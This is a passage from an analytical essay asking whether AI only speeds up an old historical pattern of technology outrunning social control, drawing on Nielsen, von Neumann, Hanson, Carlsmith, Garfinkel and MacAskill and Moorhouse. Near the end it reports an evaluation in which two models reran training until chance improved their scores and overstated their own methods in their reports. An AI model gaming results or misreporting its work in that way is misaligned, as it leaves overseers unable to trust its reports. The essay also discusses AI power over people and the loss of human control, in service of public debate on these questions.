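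But the railway company had unusually strong reasons to act. Collisions were sudden and obvious, they cost the company money, and it had the authority to change its own rules. The mill towns of the same period had none of these advantages when their water made people ill, and they waited decades for proper sewers.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) develops this distinction. Nielsen says markets supply safety well when a danger harms customers quickly and visibly. His example is the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, which crashed several times in the early 1950s. Airlines lost confidence in it, and rival manufacturers learned from its faults. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. The loop is weak or absent when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread thinly across many people, as with leaded petrol or carbon dioxide.

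The Comet also shows how much such a loop can depend on government. British government investigators worked out why two Comets had broken up in flight, partly by putting a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changing the pressure until the metal cracked. They published the results, so Boeing and other rivals could use them. Without the investigation, airlines would have known that Comets crashed but not how to build a safer jet.

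Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. The market solved this obvious problem when manufacturers switched to CFCs, but the switch created another problem that took decades to discover. Nielsen notes that DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before it backed the restrictions, and expected to profit from selling them. The rapid response in 1987 was therefore partly due to an unusual overlap of public and private interests. Cheap substitutes also helped with matches, since a safer compound came into use around 1898, before the Americans acted.

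### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why control may instead fall behind. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

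Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse if evidence of harm takes as long to appear as before. Over the ten years a harm might take to appear, use of a technology grows fourfold if it doubles every five years and 32-fold if it doubles every two. Better science can shorten some of these waits, but others are biological, and better communications cannot shorten them. The cancer most closely associated with asbestos, for example, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

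The European Environment Agency adds in its 2013 volume that a product has often changed by the time scientists confirm that it causes harm. Its makers can then claim that an older version caused the problem. The agency also thinks that people are adopting technology faster than they did in 2001 and that governments are reacting more slowly to complex problems, but it doesn't measure either trend.

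Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. He advised choosing technologies that would be easy to correct if they turned out badly, and avoiding dependence on a single design. Governments eventually got rid of CFCs and leaded petrol, even though both were deeply entrenched. How hard it is to correct a mistake late depends on which alternatives are available.

Legal scholars have a related worry, which they call the pacing problem. A 2011 book on it, edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down. The American workplace safety agency offers some evidence that regulators have slowed. In January 1974, a manufacturer reported that workers exposed to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, had died of a rare liver cancer. The agency issued a permanent limit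 that October. A new rule for silica dust, which it began work on in 1997, took until 2016. Congress's auditors found that the standards the agency issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

Much of the added time went to legal and economic reviews, which protect people from badly designed rules. A government that acts early may also restrict something harmless, but that mistake seems fairly rare for environmental hazards. The European Environment Agency reports that a review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four as false alarms.

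Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, has argued that most existing law applies to new technology without difficulty, and that real problems arise only in particular areas. Laws against fraud, for example, also cover fraud by email. By contrast, an American statute of 1986 let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because its drafters assumed that nobody would leave messages on a server for that long. Counting the statutes that legislators have not amended can therefore exaggerate the pacing problem, though some of the gaps are serious.

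### Running out of room

Railways and telegraphs also let societies use speed without anyone having to think or decide faster. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that societies absorbed the earlier stages of the industrial revolution in this way. Reaction times, habits and other human limits fix how long most activities take, so faster technology mainly let people carry them out over a larger area rather than in less time.

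Suppose an official can spend one day travelling to an inspection. On horseback he might cover 40 kilometres, and by train 600. The train lets him travel fifteen times as far, so he can supervise an area 225 times as large. But no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Once he can get anywhere in a day, greater speed no longer extends his reach and only reduces the time available to respond. An intercontinental missile, for example, arrives in about half an hour, so a government has only that long to decide what to do.

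Von Neumann thought that by 1955 the world was "running out of room". By 1940, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small to survive a major military defeat, and he thought nuclear weapons would soon leave every country as exposed. He expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

This account simplifies the history. The telegraph cut the time to deliver a message between London and India from weeks to hours. The historian Stephen Kern has argued that diplomats in July 1914 could not cope with the pace of telegrams and ultimatums, and von Neumann himself traced parts of the crisis he described to that year. Expansion into new territory often just moved the tensions to other people, such as the Sudanese defeated at Omdurman.

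Societies have also found ways to cope that need no extra territory. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. The link was a small control revolution of the kind Beniger described, and it helped with the problem von Neumann had identified.

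His forecasts were mixed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would soon control the climate, and neither happened. But he wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Governments signed their first climate treaty 37 years later, and yearly emissions have risen by more than half since then. Climate change fits his argument well, because it affects the whole Earth and no country can move away from it.

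Von Neumann did not want to ban dangerous technologies. He thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and that any authority able to enforce a worldwide ban would already have solved the underlying political problem. He saw safety only in a long series of small, correct decisions. His most hopeful answer to whether people could adjust quickly enough was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble".

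That hope is an argument from history, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. If earlier societies survived because they had room to expand, their survival is weak evidence about a society that has none. The decades since 1955 are better evidence, because people survived them without new territory. But economic growth has not accelerated since about 1970, so those decades were not a test of his claim that the world could no longer absorb further acceleration as it had before.

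Nielsen considers the argument for a world where technology gives small groups more power to do harm. He accepts that people have so far coped surprisingly well. Over the past four centuries, individuals became more powerful, yet most people became much safer because institutions and habits of cooperation protected them better. He would leave the problem to future generations if he did not expect artificial superintelligence (ASI), his term for a system that could quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than people.

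He is concerned that ASI would speed up the creation of new dangers. He recognises that intelligence is not the only limit on research, since many experiments take time, but he expects ASI to remove enough of today's obstacles to speed up science greatly. In terms of *M*, the pace would rise sharply, and the response lag would have to shrink just as sharply. ASI might also help shorten the lag by finding flaws and designing defences. But if the speed-up is uneven and human decisions take as long as before, faster detection alone will not be enough.

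People can respond to a threat before it causes a disaster. Nielsen points to the treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer as cases where the expectation of harm was enough to prompt action, and he thinks humanity responds better the worse a threat appears. But this works only if people broadly agree that the threat is real, and they do not agree about ASI. He therefore wants people to speed up work on safety along with work on more powerful technology, an approach he calls "coceleration". He says markets will fund only part of this, because companies have little short-term reason to pay for protection against harms their customers cannot see.

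## Whether AI only continues an old lack of control

Step 4 of the argument from history is that AI is a further acceleration of the same kind. ITIF defended this by tracing AI back through earlier computing. The economist Robin Hanson, who divided history into growth modes, argues more radically that our descendants were always going to become more powerful than us and stop sharing our values. If no generation has ever controlled what came after it, AI can hardly take that control away.

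### Machines as descendants

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at an institute that studied the dangers of advanced AI, described machines that would surpass people at science, manufacturing, persuasion and strategy. People could not bargain with such machines, because the machines could produce anything people had to offer, and produce it better. Unless someone had programmed the machines to preserve what people value, they might destroy it as a side effect of pursuing something else.

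Hanson's short reply, reproduced online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, quotes this warning but replaces the words for machines with "descendants". The passage still makes sense, because on Hanson's account the worry follows from three long trends that have little to do with machines:

1. Human capacity has grown, which once meant mainly more people and now also means richer ones.
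2. Its growth has sped up, mostly in a few large jumps.
3. Values have changed too, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster.

If change speeds up and people live at least as long as before, each lifetime contains more change. The old then share the world with younger people who have more power and different values. Hanson concluded that faster change means more conflict between generations, whether the younger generation is machines or "biological meat".

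To estimate roughly how strong the effect could be, suppose values shift by a fixed amount each time world output doubles. By Hanson's estimate, a seventy-year life in a farming society spanned about 0.08 of a doubling. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, it spans 3.7 doublings, or 47 times as much. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson expects technological and economic change to become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. At fifty times the recent pace, 3.7 doublings would take about 17 months.

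The third trend is the weakest of the three, because nobody has a good measure of how fast values change. Changes in values also seem only loosely linked to economic growth. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021, while the economy grew more slowly than it had in the 1960s. But Hanson is right that people now see large changes in values within their own lifetimes. The marriage example also suggests that generations can disagree deeply without fighting, since Americans settled the matter through courts and elections.

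Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until researchers could build AI with a transparent design and stable, desirable goals. Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians" because he thought they would sacrifice growth in capacity to keep control of what their descendants want, much as political totalitarians sacrifice economic growth to keep control of society. He doubted that a slowdown was feasible and disliked the concentration of power needed to stop every rival team, but he admitted that the idea deserved a place among the possible responses.

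### Seven worries about the future

Hanson extended the argument in *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), where he writes that most issues people have with AI are really issues with the future, and that AI might only "accelerate the schedule". Some of his seven examples are everyday policy questions, such as who should pay for the electricity and noise of data centres, or how to divide credit between the makers of a tool and its users. Others are much larger, such as people's drift away from the surroundings they evolved in, which began long before AI. Another is that altering human bodies and brains enough carries some risk of ending consciousness without anyone noticing, because nobody knows which physical systems produce it.

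Hanson's example about wages shows how much the timing matters. Wages rose in recent centuries because wealth grew faster than population. He expects them to fall back to subsistence eventually, once people find ways to make the population grow faster. AI could cause this much sooner, since software can be copied quickly. If AI systems could do almost all human work, wages would fall to the cost of running an AI system, which he estimates is well below what a person needs to live.

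How soon wages might fall affects what people ought to do now. A fall ten years from now would hit people who already have mortgages, whereas a fall several centuries away would affect people not yet born and leave generations to prepare. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson recommends that workers buy insurance that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. The payouts would come from a worldwide portfolio of AI systems and the things they need, such as hardware, energy and land. Hardly anyone would buy insurance against a fall in wages that was centuries away.

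Hanson's own advice also used to depend on when he expected human-level AI to arrive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he thought it was at least a century away. He compared building a field of AI safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. That was a reasonable case for waiting if his estimate was right, but AI has since progressed much faster than the estimate implied.

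Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, offers another answer to people who say that AI is different because it is fast. He is not sure why he should care about clock time rather than how many events the creatures involved experience. This fits awkwardly with his 2012 argument that generations come into sharper conflict because people still live for seventy or eighty years while the world changes faster. That argument relies on clock time. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might experience a year as a long period of gradual change, but a retired teacher would still experience it as one year.

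### What nobody chose

Garfinkel, the critic of the long hyperbolic trend, also argues that it is unclear what people fear losing when they talk about "humanity losing control of its future". As long as societies compete and their cultures drift, he says, no generation really gets to choose the future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting, that states would grow larger or that slavery would become common. Nobody decided on the change to modern industrial life either, and hardly anyone understood it while it was happening.

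Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains how competition can produce a world that few people want. For example, farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Farming harmed people's health, and most would probably have refused the change if anyone could have offered them a choice. Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, calls this kind of future evolutionary.

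Yet people have sometimes chosen how their societies develop, at least on the scale of centuries. Constitutions and religions have long kept features that do not obviously help a society compete. Garfinkel lists slavery among the things that nobody chose, but Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, after a long public campaign and while the trade was still profitable. Hanson himself says that fifty years ago the public saw a future of nuclear energy unusually clearly and "basically voted no". People who can reject a major technology have some control over the future, even if Hanson thinks they used it badly.

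In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano starts from the opposite premise to Hanson's. He describes human thought and discussion about the future as a powerful force that now steers the world, and argues that AI may weaken it. The historical record supports a view between the two. Nobody planned the large transitions, but people have had real influence over particular practices, and have had more of it recently than in the Stone Age. Assadi warns that this influence may be temporary, because rich societies can sustain practices that put them at a disadvantage and poorer ones might not be able to.

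### Three clearer worries

Garfinkel did not want to dismiss the fear of AI, and he suggested three clearer ways to state it. The first is that even the most powerful individuals may have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them. The second is that people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. The third is that humanity may have a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time, and may miss it.

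He illustrates the first with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Many people in history have been in a similar position, including slaves and serfs, but never everyone at once, because the slaves had human owners.

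The spread of farming may be a precedent for the second worry, but Garfinkel thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. That would be terrible even if we were at least as free to choose the outcome as they were.

None of the three requires AI systems to disobey anyone. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity for coordination to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and better reactor design would not have saved it. So making AI do what its users want may not be enough.

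The third worry is also a reply to the claim that people cannot lose what they never had. A ten-year-old has never run her own life, but anyone who made sure she never did would be taking something from her. One reader of Garfinkel's post put the worry more strongly, saying that if AI will end up in control one way or another, shaping how that happens is humanity's first and last chance to choose its future.

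How likely is it that humanity would miss the chance? Assadi considers three conditions that might keep competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that help a country compete but harm everyone in the long run. Countries could also coordinate closely without a government, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are absent, then the probability *P* of an evolutionary future satisfies

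*P* ≥ *a* × *b* × *c*

where *a* is the chance that no world government forms, *b* is the chance that strong coordination also fails, given that, and *c* is the chance that defence also gains no such advantage, given both. Someone who put each at 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Getting the minimum below 1 per cent would require putting each at about one in five.

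Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for the spots and moved along one spot each day. They were a small group of neighbours and did their own monitoring by watching one another's boats, but countries developing military technology often cannot see what their rivals are doing.

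AI might make deliberate control possible for the first time. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and people could copy them, correct errors in the copies and restore an earlier version if a system's goals began to drift. A civilisation that relied on such systems to enforce its rules might keep the same values indefinitely.

This is close to the value totalitarianism that Hanson fears, and his fear seems justified if a small group chooses the values. Garfinkel points out that missing a chance to choose the future is a loss only if the people choosing would have done better than the default. Given that choice, most Europeans in 1700 would have locked in beliefs about religion, women and slavery that few people now defend.

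### How far values can drift

Human biology may limit how far cultures drift apart. The anthropologist Donald Brown listed hundreds of features that he believed occur in every known society, including music, jokes and marriage. Garfinkel grants that biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. He therefore considers AI a natural focus for anyone who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values.

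Hanson thinks people are much more pliable than this suggests. Anthropologists have documented enormous variety among cultures, and genetic engineering could remove some of the remaining limits. That variety includes horrors. Greeks and Romans abandoned unwanted babies, and Romans watched people kill each other for entertainment. But Romans also loved some of their children, enjoyed good meals and wanted their friends to think well of them, and a mind that didn't start from human nature might share none of these traits.

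Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that an AI's training is a poor guide to what it will want once it becomes far more powerful. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek calories and reproduce, but they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Hanson objected that human descendants will also change under selection and training, so the same reasoning would imply that they too will kill anyone weaker and create nothing of value. He also doubts that past training is no guide at all, and suggests that people might have a long time to react to how AI systems behave and reward the behaviour they like.

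His reply works against the claim that all selection and training lead to alien values, but it is weaker against the claim that AI may drift further than people because it starts with a different kind of mind. A child born in 2100 will have almost the same kind of brain as her great-grandparents, while an AI system does not inherit a human brain, even if it learned from human writing.

Hanson expects AI systems to resemble people anyway, because their makers will design them to fit jobs and social roles that people created. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument by comparing AI systems to dogs. Natural selection often favours selfishness, but breeders selected most dogs for friendliness, and AI companies likewise want systems that customers like. Boudry considers an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems remain domesticated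 only while people decide which of them to build and release.

Rob Bensinger, who posted Hanson's 2012 reply, objected to the word "descendant". People also make nuclear weapons and computer viruses, but calling a virus our child would not be a reason to treat it like one. Anyone who uses the word would have to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. Bensinger also thought the charge of brainwashing applied equally to every choice, because if building a friendly AI imposes values on it, so does building an unfriendly one.

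In 2026 Hanson answered that AI systems "will literally be descended from us" and inherit many of our features. He added that ancestors have usually made great sacrifices for their descendants, even when they disapproved of how those descendants lived. That is true of parents, but parents have strong instincts to care for their children, and most children care for them in return. We cannot infer from either fact how a machine will treat its makers. Hanson needs evidence about which features AI systems inherit to support his forecast.

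### Law and the power to enforce it

Hanson thinks law could restrain AI systems as it restrains people, even if the systems had strange values. Working adults could, in principle, kill every retired person and take their property. He says economists do not think kindness is the main reason workers refrain. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who starts one violent seizure of property has to worry about becoming the target of the next.

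The last of these reasons might apply to AI systems too. Newer models will overtake today's, so a system that cared about its own future might want a firm rule that obsolete minds keep their property. But workers have other reasons to spare the retired, many of whom are their parents. Most workers also expect to be old one day, whereas no AI system will become an elderly human.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raises another problem with this part of Hanson's case. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he doubts that laws protecting people will keep working if AI systems hold most of the hard power. One reader answered that AI systems might never unite against humanity, just as clever people do not unite against everyone else. That would help, but division among the powerful has not always protected the weak. Britain, France and Spain all had courts and property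 law, and they fought each other repeatedly in North America, yet the people already living there lost most of their land.

### Would the Greeks have approved?

Carlsmith takes Hanson's claims about human descendants more seriously than his claims about AI. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it with suspicion because it belongs to a different group. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the accusation, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless; Hanson denies both differences, so he puts the extra fear down to favouritism towards one's own group.

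Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AI systems that fit into the economy will have humanlike values. He points out that some differences justify fear, as when a neighbour likes to murder people. But he finds it important and uncomfortable that human values might drift just as far without AI, through competition and accident rather than careful thought.

We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix their values in place, but Carlsmith thinks this appeal to history is a poor test. Almost any beings would be glad that nobody replaced them with beings who have other values. If we accidentally created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad too.

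Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve of our values after thinking them over. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If patient discussion could have persuaded him that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. In that case, values have improved as well as changed, and there is some reason to trust the future with our values.

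Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, so if we have as little control over the future as they had, we should expect our descendants to horrify us. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. But if Hanson is right, people who care about the future have a reason to seek more influence over it, with or without AI.

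Carlsmith thinks people should leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection, rather than fix today's values forever. He also rejects Hanson's talk of brainwashing, because influencing which people will exist is different from changing the mind of someone who already exists. Still, he shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control future people, and thinks efforts to control AI should prompt the same discomfort.

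### If nobody was steering

Hanson's view supports step 4 of the argument from history but weakens the steps before it. The view is compatible with step 2, because societies can govern the effects of a change they never chose. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, for example, but legislators could still require employers to compensate injured workers. However, if competition and drift determined the overall direction of change, good institutions don't deserve much credit for where it led.

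Hanson writes that people have benefited from change overall so far, "but maybe we just got lucky", and he allows that a central power able to halt unwanted change worldwide may be worth considering. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he credits past progress partly to ignorance, because he thinks most people fear change and would have voted against most of it if they had understood what was coming.

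This also makes our satisfaction weaker evidence. Carlsmith's point about the Greeks applies to everyone who now judges farming or industry a success, because those changes helped form the values we judge them by. Nearly anyone, including a hunter-gatherer, would recognise longer lives and fewer dead children as gains. It is much less clear that a hunter-gatherer would approve of working for a boss or living among strangers.

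Language models have made a world full of capable machines easy to imagine. Hanson worries most that voters who can foresee such a change will stop it, then the next, until progress ends. His worry is reasonable if those changes would have turned out well. But if earlier generations were merely lucky that change turned out well for them, their experience gives little reason to expect the same of future changes.

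## Whether AI will change society faster than earlier technologies

Speed is the simplest reason to think that AI breaks the historical pattern. Hanson argues that AI may only bring forward changes that would have come anyway. Even if he is right, a society that could absorb those changes over a hundred years might not manage them in ten.

### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine the discoveries and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, people land on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War is over within seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother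 Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and speech, history would take the same course, only faster. Kennedy's 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought, learning and institutional schedules do not keep up. They compare it to living through the last century's changes while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Officials in Washington spent nearly twelve hours receiving and decoding one long Soviet message. That was a small part of the thirteen-day crisis, but it would have been more than a third of the same crisis compressed tenfold, to 31 hours.

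A made-up example, not from their paper, shows how much a few slow steps can matter. Suppose a government normally takes ten years to deal with a new problem. Four of those years are spent on steps that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for an election or finding out whether a chemical causes cancer. AI makes the rest ten times as fast, so the other six years shrink to about seven months and the response takes 4.6 years. But if technology is also moving ten times as fast, by the time the government finishes, technology will have changed as much as it used to in 46 years.

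More generally, suppose a response used to take *L* years, of which *F* were fixed, and everything else speeds up by a factor of *s*. The change that arrives before the response is complete, in years at the old pace, is

*L* + (*s* − 1) × *F*

With no fixed steps, the answer is ten years however fast everything goes. A single fixed year raises it to 19.

Research has fixed steps too. If clinical trials take up four years of a ten-year research project, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the project only 2.2 times as fast. If all research were like that, technology would advance at 2.2 times the old pace. The government would still need 4.6 years, and in that time it would face ten years' worth of change at the old pace, the same amount as before. So asymmetric acceleration leaves governments further behind only if research has fewer fixed steps than government does, which is much more plausible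 for software than for medicine.

### From research effort to progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not if companies keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. They reason as follows:

1. The world's human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many copies each year.
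3. At some point AI systems will contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. From then on, total research effort will grow at something like the AI rate.
4. More research effort will produce faster technological progress.

Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the human rate of 4 per cent. But progress would speed up by much less than 600 times, because research has diminishing returns. Economists often write this as

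*g* = *c* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *g* is the rate at which technology improves, *E* is research effort, *A* is the level that technology has already reached and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The exponent *β* is greater than 0 because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Raising *g* tenfold therefore takes more than ten times the effort, and the effort must keep growing as *A* rises. Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or almost to double every year.

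Their cautious scenario goes far beyond that. It assumes that companies can no longer make training runs larger and that progress in AI research does not speed up further progress, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. The forecast could therefore hold even if its growth rates are far off. It depends more on the assumption that AI effort can replace human effort at all.

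Counting copies of a model is much easier than measuring what they contribute. If a model can't identify worthwhile research questions, running a million copies of it won't fix that. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it fairly likely that AI will match human researchers within two decades, but they admit that benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between directions and may wait days for a result.

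The other difficulty is that research also needs experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in AI effort to 10,000-fold, which may be too little. Suppose experiments and equipment matter as much as thinking, so that progress depends on the square root of the two multiplied together. If the amount of experimental work stayed the same, thinking would have to grow 360,000-fold to have the effect of a 600-fold increase in both. Growth in their cautious scenario would still exceed that figure, but by a much smaller margin.

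Even this calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. One reader works through the opposite assumption in an online discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. If programmers spend half their time on work other than writing code, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work, then instant coding can at most double their output. If experiments limit science in the same way, extra thinking soon stops helping.

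MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which might have taken millions of years of researchers' time using laboratory methods.

They also point out that overall progress is an average, so it could be very fast even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This defends the forecast but makes it less relevant to government. Legislatures would have little need to respond to a century of progress in pure mathematics in ten years, but they would need to respond to equally fast progress in breaking into computers, which requires little laboratory work.

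### Why useful inventions spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and deciding to use those products, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A company may produce a better model every few months, but a hospital still has to buy it, test it, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to come "on the timescale of decades", and think people can stay in control without drastic measures.

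Factory electrification is the standard example of slow diffusion, and Rinehart (2026) used it in testimony to the US Senate. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor achieved little. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until they needed a new factory. The main benefits to American manufacturing came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

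Rinehart also mentions the farm tractor, which is a more complicated case. Early tractors spread quickly among farmers whose crops suited them, while other farmers had to wait for better designs. AI has followed a similar pattern so far, spreading very quickly in programming and more slowly elsewhere. If the reason is the same, the delay depends partly on what the technology can do, and faster invention would shorten it.

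AI may also spread faster than electricity did because the devices and networks it needs are already in place. Anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day a company releases it. And an AI agent might help a firm reorganise its work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. But an agent can't shorten a union negotiation or make a regulator trust a new product that has no safety record.

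Slow diffusion is also little comfort if a few users can cause the harm, since a weapon can change everyone's situation even if most people never adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse and recommend making society more resilient to it. But the history of factories helps little in judging how fast such dangers will arrive, because one capable group may be enough to cause them.

### How fast AI research is moving

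Events since 2025 have tested parts of both accounts. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, roughly as MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, since they thought progress would speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning. But computers can check many proofs, so an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and find out at once which work, whereas most research has no such test.

AI systems can also complete much longer tasks on their own. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, collects METR's estimates of the longest tasks that leading models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. The increase since 2024 amounts to about four doublings in less than two years, which is faster than the doubling about every seven months that MacAskill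 and Moorhouse used in their extrapolation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The forecast matters most if AI can improve AI, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Epoch asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip. The better model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, invented a method that achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for its slower training.

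The other model, Anthropic's Fable 5, achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more useful than they were. Owen and Bye therefore had to check everything by hand. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper did better but still didn't match it. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye say progress has been "exceptionally fast", but the result shows these models could not yet replace the people who had the original idea.

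*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, reports a similar result from two case studies. AI agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors rejected both results.

Models can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. They reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI,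 and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. He thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and that people who were surprised by the result should have expected it.

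*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why even doubling the pace of AI progress is a large effect. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If the two contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra puts this factor at two to three. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the factor, to between four and nine times its old level. Remaining ideas are also harder to find after several months of faster progress, so she estimates that labour must rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

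Cotra sees this as a warning, because a naive extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation also illustrates how much bottlenecks can limit progress, since ten times the labour only doubled the pace. If AI labour keeps multiplying, progress could become very fast even with heavily diminishing returns. But the extrapolation depends on companies finding enough computing power for the experiments, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

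### Spending, adoption and output

Faster AI research does not necessarily mean faster change in society. So far, AI's clearest economic effect has been the construction it has set off. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres and their power supply will require investment averaging about 3.6 per cent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took.

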